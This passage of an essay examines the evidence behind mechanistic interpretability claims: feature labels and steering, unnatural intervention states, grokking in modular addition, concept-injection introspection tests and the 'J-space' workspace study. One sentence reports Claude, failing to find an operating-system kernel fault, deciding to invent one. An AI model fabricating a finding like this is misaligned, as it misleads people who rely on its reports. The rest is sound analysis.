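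Their main example was a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. Steering with it had the intended effect, as did steering with features for sadness, lists and hypothetical statements.

Other features were less predictable. The table shows what the model wrote when they steered it with different strengths:

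| Label of the feature | Prompt | Strength | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | "My favorite drink is" | 0 | A margarita |
| | | 2 | Coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | 5 | Coffee |
| | | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | 0 | Baseball |
| | | 1 | Soccer |
| | | 2 | Tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | 0 | Hummingbird |
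| | | 2, 5 or 10 | American robin |

Some labels were wrong. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, a story about a funeral mentioned a casket instead of a coffin. Another feature, supposedly about drinks, was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. A third, labelled as being about climate change, was active on over 96% of all tokens.

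Ronge and colleagues also compared five features in one layer that all had labels about drinks, coffee or cafés. For each feature, they chose ten terms that fit its label. If the labels described real differences, each feature should have responded to its own ten terms more strongly than the other four features did. Only two of the five did.

These examples show that failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues chose them for illustration and say they lacked the resources for a representative survey. They also fixed the random seed, which determines how the model picks among likely tokens, and the table shows only one continuation for each setting. The change from baseball to soccer might therefore be weak evidence about the tennis feature. A survey would need many seeds and a comparison with steering in random directions.

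Anthropic's researchers had already said that people should treat labels as hypotheses and that not every feature has a single clear meaning. This is a good reply to some of the failures. The "coff" feature behaved consistently when the researchers measured it and when they steered with it, so it may be a real feature with the wrong label, much as John found a body but mistook it for a rug.

It is a weaker defence of steering as a safety tool, because someone who wants to suppress a dangerous topic has to know which feature to change. Anthropic's researchers also found that steering 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's general performance. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no effect at all would pass this test too. They would rather judge features by what happens when someone changes them, as regulators judge a drug mainly by its effects on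 patients. Joshi and colleagues think causal analysis is still necessary, because without it nobody can say when an effect seen in one set of tests should appear elsewhere.

### States the network never enters by itself

An intervention can also mislead by putting a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens when researchers copy activations between runs. Imagine a network with two activations, whose natural states all lie within a circle of radius r around zero. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. If a researcher takes the first activation from one and the second from the other, the result can be (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

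√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

which is well outside the circle. They prove that enough swaps will produce unnatural states for almost any shape of region, except for rectangular ones whose sides line up with the activations.

They then examined three methods in real language models: steering with an average difference, rebuilding activity with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping activity after a learned transformation. In all three, the altered states differed measurably from the natural ones. Some published experiments use much stronger interventions, multiplying a feature's value by up to 15.

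An unnatural state is sometimes harmless. If the next step of the computation multiplies the activity by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the change has no effect on the result. In other cases, it may activate a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The output could then be exactly what the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. This would be an artefact, since the intervention itself would have created the mechanism that seemed to confirm the hypothesis.

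Grant and colleagues think the harm depends on the claim being made, and they do not conclude that the methods are invalid or that earlier findings are wrong. Which pathway is responsible matters for explaining a model's normal behaviour, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output. As a first step towards a remedy, they add a penalty for unnatural states when training the transformation used for swaps. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty made the altered states more natural without reducing the accuracy of the swaps.

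### More than one set of features

Even if every intervention worked perfectly, researchers might find different features depending on how they searched. Joshi and colleagues argue that an autoencoder finds one compact description of a model's activity, but the method doesn't guarantee that it is the only one. High scores for the labels don't rule out other descriptions, since Joshi and colleagues cite research in which labels scored well even on random structure.

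The sparsest description of a network's activity may not be the right one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length 1, so that a red circle is the sum of "red" and "circle". An autoencoder could learn these six features, or nine features, one for each combination. Both sets reconstruct the activity perfectly. With six features, a red circle activates two, each with a value of 1, so the penalty for active features is 2λ. With nine, it activates one feature with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. If the autoencoder has enough room, training would therefore favour the nine combinations, even though the network has separate directions for colour and shape.

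Something similar may have happened with Claude. An autoencoder with 1 million features had a single feature for San Francisco, while one with 4 million had two and one with 34 million had eleven. Anthropic's researchers call this feature splitting and think that larger autoencoders reveal finer detail. They may be right, as a stronger microscope reveals more parts of a cell. But unlike a microscope, an autoencoder can also divide a continuous range at points where no boundary exists.

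Features can be real even if more than one list of them describes the model. People can describe a position on a map by latitude and longitude or by distance and direction from a town, and both descriptions are accurate. But the existence of several lists is a reason not to say that any one of them contains *the* units of the model's computation. To say that, researchers would need evidence that the network uses the features on that list separately, for example colour in one calculation and shape in another.

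Finding some features is also far from explaining a network entirely in terms of them. Programs often use variables that stand for nothing in the input or output, such as a counter that records how many times a step has run. If a model has such variables, nobody will recognise them by reading the passages in which they are active. Some knowledge may not be stored as a feature. For example, a chess program may choose a move because it has searched thousands of later positions, without representing the reason anywhere. Finding a feature that is active on Arabic text also does not explain how the model recognises Arabic, which might depend on grammar or only on the alphabet.

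Defenders of features can accept all this and still claim that some features are real. Someone looking for signs of deception in a model needs to find only one such feature, but someone who wants to declare a model safe because none of its listed features is dangerous needs a complete list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not assume that every feature is a direction, but they think the field depends on a conjecture that people can understand most of what matters for a network's behaviour. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true.

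### Steering as an intervention

Steering meets some of Woodward's conditions on an intervention more easily than others. If a feature has a direction v of length 1, adding αv raises the feature's strength by exactly α, so steering causes the intended change. Researchers can also easily keep steering independent of other causes of the output, because they can run the same prompt with and without it while holding everything else fixed. Physicians testing a drug can't make this comparison, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same moment.

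Steering does not fully control the feature, because the feature's final strength still depends on the prompt. Setting the feature to a fixed value, or copying its value from another run, would fully control it at that point in the network. Even then, later layers may restore what the researcher changed, as they partly did in Othello-GPT.

The main difficulty is making sure that steering affects the output only through the intended feature. If another feature has a direction u, also of length 1, then adding αv changes its strength by α(u · v), where u · v measures how much the two directions overlap. With an overlap of 0.2 and α equal to 10, the other feature changes by 2. Llama 3.1 has 4,096 dimensions at the point where Ronge and colleagues used their autoencoders, so the 32,768 feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. A large α may also activate a pathway that the model does not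 normally use. Like Semmelweis's handwashing, steering can change several things at once and still have the effect the researcher wanted.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using the smallest steering strength that works, steering in random directions as a comparison, and checking that related abilities stay the same. The best evidence comes from correctly predicting a detailed pattern of changes. In Othello-GPT, changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, while most of the board stays the same. An accidental side effect would be unlikely to produce the right pattern in game after game.

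### Using a feature to study something else

Hacking's stricter test is whether researchers use an entity as a tool to study something else. Much steering does not meet this test, because researchers change a feature to learn what that feature is, as Thomson did with cathode rays.

Li and colleagues went further with Othello-GPT. They changed squares of the internal board one at a time, measured how much each change affected the network's prediction of a move, and mapped the squares on which the prediction depended. They were now using the board representation as an instrument to study how the network chooses moves. This comes close to passing Hacking's test, although the instrument and the object of study were parts of the same small network.

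Researchers have also injected the direction for a known concept into language models to test whether the models can report on their own internal states. This fits Hacking's pattern well if the direction represents the concept, which the researchers have to establish separately.

Joshi and colleagues mention a different kind of use, in which researchers extracted concepts from a chess-playing network and these helped grandmasters improve. The players' improvement is evidence from outside the network that the concepts capture something true about chess. But the grandmasters could have learned from the concepts even if the network never used them to choose its moves. To show that it did use them, researchers would still have to change the corresponding activity and see whether the network played differently.

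## Explaining a capability and giving it the right name

Researchers can know that a model has an ability, and how to alter that ability, without knowing the mechanism behind it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce the phenomenon being explained. Knowing the mechanism helps researchers predict how the model will handle untested inputs and which changes will affect the ability.

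Knowing the mechanism can also settle which ability the model has. Mason and Raff could distinguish the stripes on the sea floor from other magnetic patterns without knowing what caused them. Abilities are different, because their names often imply something about causes. A model that has memorised the answers and one that works them out may get the same score even though they have different abilities.

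### A network that adds on a clock

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in unusual detail how a small network they had trained adds numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained the network on about 30% of the 113², or 12,769, possible questions. It first memorised those and failed on the rest. Much later in training it began to get the rest right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

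The network treats each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it does the following:

1. It turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the sum, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), and adds up the scores from several frequencies.

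A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer may come very close to 1 at one frequency, but not at all of them. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores for 100 + 50 are:

| k | Score for 37, the right answer | Score for 45 |
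|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activity. When they removed the five frequencies, the network could no longer do the task, while removing the others did no harm. They also found that the wave-based circuit had been growing well before the score on new questions jumped. Studying the mechanism therefore showed that an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had developed gradually.

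As Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, a good explanation has to match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. A list of all 12,769 answers would match this network's outputs without explaining how the network computes them.

This requirement soon mattered. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that similar networks can learn another method, in which they average the two positions on the circle instead of multiplying. The horizontal coordinate of the average is

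½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the vertical coordinate has the same first factor. The direction of the midpoint therefore depends on the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b. If the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is near the centre and that frequency says little about the answer. Both kinds of network can get every sum right, but only the averaging kind has scores that vary in this way. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such behavioural signs of a particular algorithm, rather than treating behaviour and mechanism as separate subjects.

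The original account also did not explain how the network's simple nonlinear units multiply. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues later showed that in related networks these units together approximate an integral. This explained a lower level of the mechanism without overturning the wave account. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should expect several correct levels of description, as biologists do when they study organs, cells and molecules.

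The evidence for detection, manipulation and understanding is about as strong here as it can be. Researchers can test the network on every possible question, disable its method by removing a few frequencies, and write down the formula it follows. An accurate name for the ability is "can add modulo 113", not "can add", because the network outputs 37 for 100 + 50.

### Reporting an injected concept

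Accounts this complete are rare for large language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of whether Claude models can notice changes to their own internal activity. For each concept, he compared the model's activity on the word for it with its activity on other words to find a direction of the kind used in steering. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials, he added the direction while the model was answering.

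When he injected the direction for text in capital letters, for example, the model reported noticing something related to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. Weaker injections tended to go undetected, and stronger ones could make the answer incoherent. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one, which is good evidence that false alarms are rare but doesn't show that they never happen.

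Steering can make a model talk about a concept, so naming the injected concept is weak evidence that the model detected the injection. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model said it had detected something before it mentioned the concept, when it could not yet have noticed the injection by reading its own answer. He also checked whether the injection made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The injections did not produce the same effect on those questions.

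Later experiments repeated the result but made it look narrower. Ely Hahami and colleagues got the same 20% success rate with Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, but the rate collapsed when they changed the wording or made the question multiple-choice. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, sorting strengths into four categories with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that large open models could often tell that something unusual had happened without being able to identify the concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". If this holds more widely, noticing an injection and naming it are separate abilities.

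*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives some evidence about how the naming works. In a version of Lindsey's test, Gurnee and colleagues injected nothing and began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which was already active while the model read the user's question. When they injected a different concept at that stage, the model usually named that one instead. Switching off the 1% of attention heads (parts that carry information from one token to another) that best relayed such concepts cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

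In these experiments, the researchers manipulated the model's activity, and the model sometimes detected the change. The researchers have identified some of the parts involved in naming the concept, but have no step-by-step account like the one for modular addition. The term "introspective awareness" therefore suggests too much. Lindsey stressed that the ability was unreliable and did not claim that it involved subjective experience, but many readers will take "awareness" to mean that. "Introspection" usually also covers a person's ordinary thoughts, whereas most of this evidence concerns states that an experimenter created. Because the experimenter chooses what to inject, they know the right answer, but success on injected states does not by itself show that the model can report on states that arise on their own.

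### Looking for unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues use global workspace theory, from neuroscience, to make a broader claim about Claude. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

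The researchers started with the ability to talk about something. They looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses an average for each layer ℓ:

J = E[∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activity in layer ℓ at token t. The derivative measures how a small change in that activity would alter the last layer's activity at t′, which is the same token or a later one. E is the average over positions in 1,000 texts. Combining J with the model's procedure for scoring tokens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging picks out the model's general readiness to say "spider", rather than a pattern's effect in one text.

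Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the activity that a few of these directions can account for. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. About 25 directions were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity.

The words in the J-space were often neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the answer. In one test, Claude copied a sentence about a painting after being told to work out 3² − 2 silently. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top in that order.

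A word could appear there without affecting the answer, so the researchers also changed the contents. They gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", which changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

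The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without affecting any reasoning. But swapping the answers themselves worked only in later layers, about 17% further on, so the model seems to have used the animal before computing the number.

Gurnee and colleagues then found a representation of the unspoken concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of its variance. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the outside part worked in only 6%.

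Their best evidence comes from a test where the same swap affected some tasks and not others. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If the swap had just pushed Claude towards everything French, the continuation would probably have changed too. The pattern held in all eight passages they tried, which is a small sample.

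If the J-space makes concepts available for any purpose, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, and in the paper's example it did. But across 16 questions of this kind about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens's directions for them may be wrong.

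### What "global workspace" implies

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but also list differences from the brain. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, while a language model passes information through its layers only once for each token. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

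Their first draft objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing response that accompanies conscious perception in people. Gurnee and colleagues then tested Claude on mixtures of two countries. If e₁ and e₂ are the lists of numbers with which the model first represents the countries, the mixture is

(1 − α)e₁ + αe₂

As α increased from 0 to 1, activity in the early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about the start of the workspace layers onward, it switched abruptly at some value of α. This resembles ignition, but a network that simply has to settle on one country might behave the same way.

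Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, separate three claims in their reply. The weakest is that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms for entering it and for affecting other processes. The strongest is that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. For the third, they list four conditions:

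| Condition | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|
| Specialised modules work in parallel | Not shown |
| The workspace has a limited capacity | About 25 directions, though the lens may miss concepts that are not single tokens |
| It broadcasts its contents to all the modules | Wide influence on later parts of the network, but no modules to receive it |
| Its current contents affect what enters next | Earlier steps affect later ones, but nobody knows how information enters |

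They also point out a selection effect. The lens finds directions by their influence on what the model will output, so their wide effects are less surprising. This objection is weaker against the Spanish experiment, where the same direction affected some tasks but not others.

Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, reports in his reply that he replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. One check was less clear, because for some questions swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He is convinced that models have a "cognitive space", or working memory, for intermediate results, but does not feel qualified to judge whether it is like a global workspace. He also says that the lens finds the variables in a computation, but not the algorithm. For instance, it shows that 21 comes before 42, but not how the model gets from one to the other.

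"Working memory" seems a better name than "workspace" for what the researchers have detected and manipulated. "Workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim to have found the theory's whole architecture, and their title is defensible if the word describes only a role. But people who accept the theory will draw larger conclusions from the word than people who don't. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is just having it in the workspace. Butlin and colleagues follow the philosopher Ned Block in distinguishing this kind of access from subjective experience, and remain highly uncertain whether language models have subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a blog post that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

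When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space directions, Claude described its own "stream of consciousness" in a flatter, more mechanical way. Its description of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, whether Claude's or anyone else's, and the experiment does not by itself show that Claude's usual descriptions of its own experience report something real.

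### The words researchers choose

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then took the names as evidence of what the programs did. He suggested using a meaningless label such as "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that the program understood something. "J-space" passes this test quite well. A reader who knew only that name and the experiments would probably conclude that Claude keeps some intermediate results where many parts of the network can use them, and would be less likely to think of consciousness.

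Claims also tend to become broader when they are presented to the public. Anthropic says in its public summary that Claude, when prevented from using its J-space, "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". In the paper, suppressing the strongest directions badly damaged multi-step reasoning, translation and sonnet writing, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Claude also did much better at math problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly.

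The same problem affects individual words in the lens. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the pattern inside the system, from its content, what the pattern represents. A pattern that represents panic need not be a state of panic, just as the printed word "panic" isn't one. In one test, Claude failed to find a fault in the kernel, or core, of an operating system and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at that moment, and Gurnee and colleagues treat such words as signs of the model's reactions. But programmers call a fatal error in the kernel a "kernel panic", so the word may have come from the subject of the task. Someone could separate these explanations by repeating the test with a fault in a program unrelated to kernels.

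### Tacit knowledge

It's also common to say that a language model "knows" that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, an article in *Philosophy of Science*, proposes a more exact description. She borrows the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies, who meant something between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement. It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produces them. Tacit knowledge requires an internal cause that corresponds to the rule, even if the rule is not written anywhere. Davies set three conditions:

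1. **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs mean something.
2. **Causal systematicity.** When several inputs follow the same pattern of meaning, a common internal cause leads from them to their outputs.
3. **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs share a property that engages the common cause.

Suppose a model correctly completes ten different sentences about the location of the Eiffel Tower. If it has memorised each sentence separately, changing what produces one answer will leave the other nine unchanged. If the answers have a common cause, changing that cause should alter all ten. An intervention can therefore distinguish two models that behave the same.

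Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail the third condition, because they represent the same thing differently in different contexts. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need not share an identical part, as long as inputs with similar meanings are close together in the model's internal space. This weaker condition establishes little by itself, because sentences about Paris and Berlin may also be close together, yet the model has to treat them differently. Budding's reply therefore depends mostly on causal systematicity.

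For evidence of that, Budding cites a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a small part of a language model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding regards this as compelling but preliminary evidence of a common cause. However, Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits to other parts of a model could work equally well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact in the part the researchers changed.

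"Knowledge" is also a loaded word because "know", like "discover", is a success word. Nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, since that is false. But after a successful edit, GPT-J would meet all three conditions for that falsehood as well as it had met them for the truth. The conditions seem to describe how a model stores and uses information, whether or not it is true. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense, and keeps the term partly because Davies and other researchers already use it.

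The conditions are useful even without the name, because they specify what evidence to look for. The modular addition network meets them well. Its inputs and outputs stand for numbers, and it uses the same five frequencies for every question, so removing those frequencies damages its answers in general. Swapping "France" for "China" gives weaker evidence of a common cause, since many of the trials failed. The injection experiments fit least well, because a model may detect a change through one mechanism and identify the concept through another.
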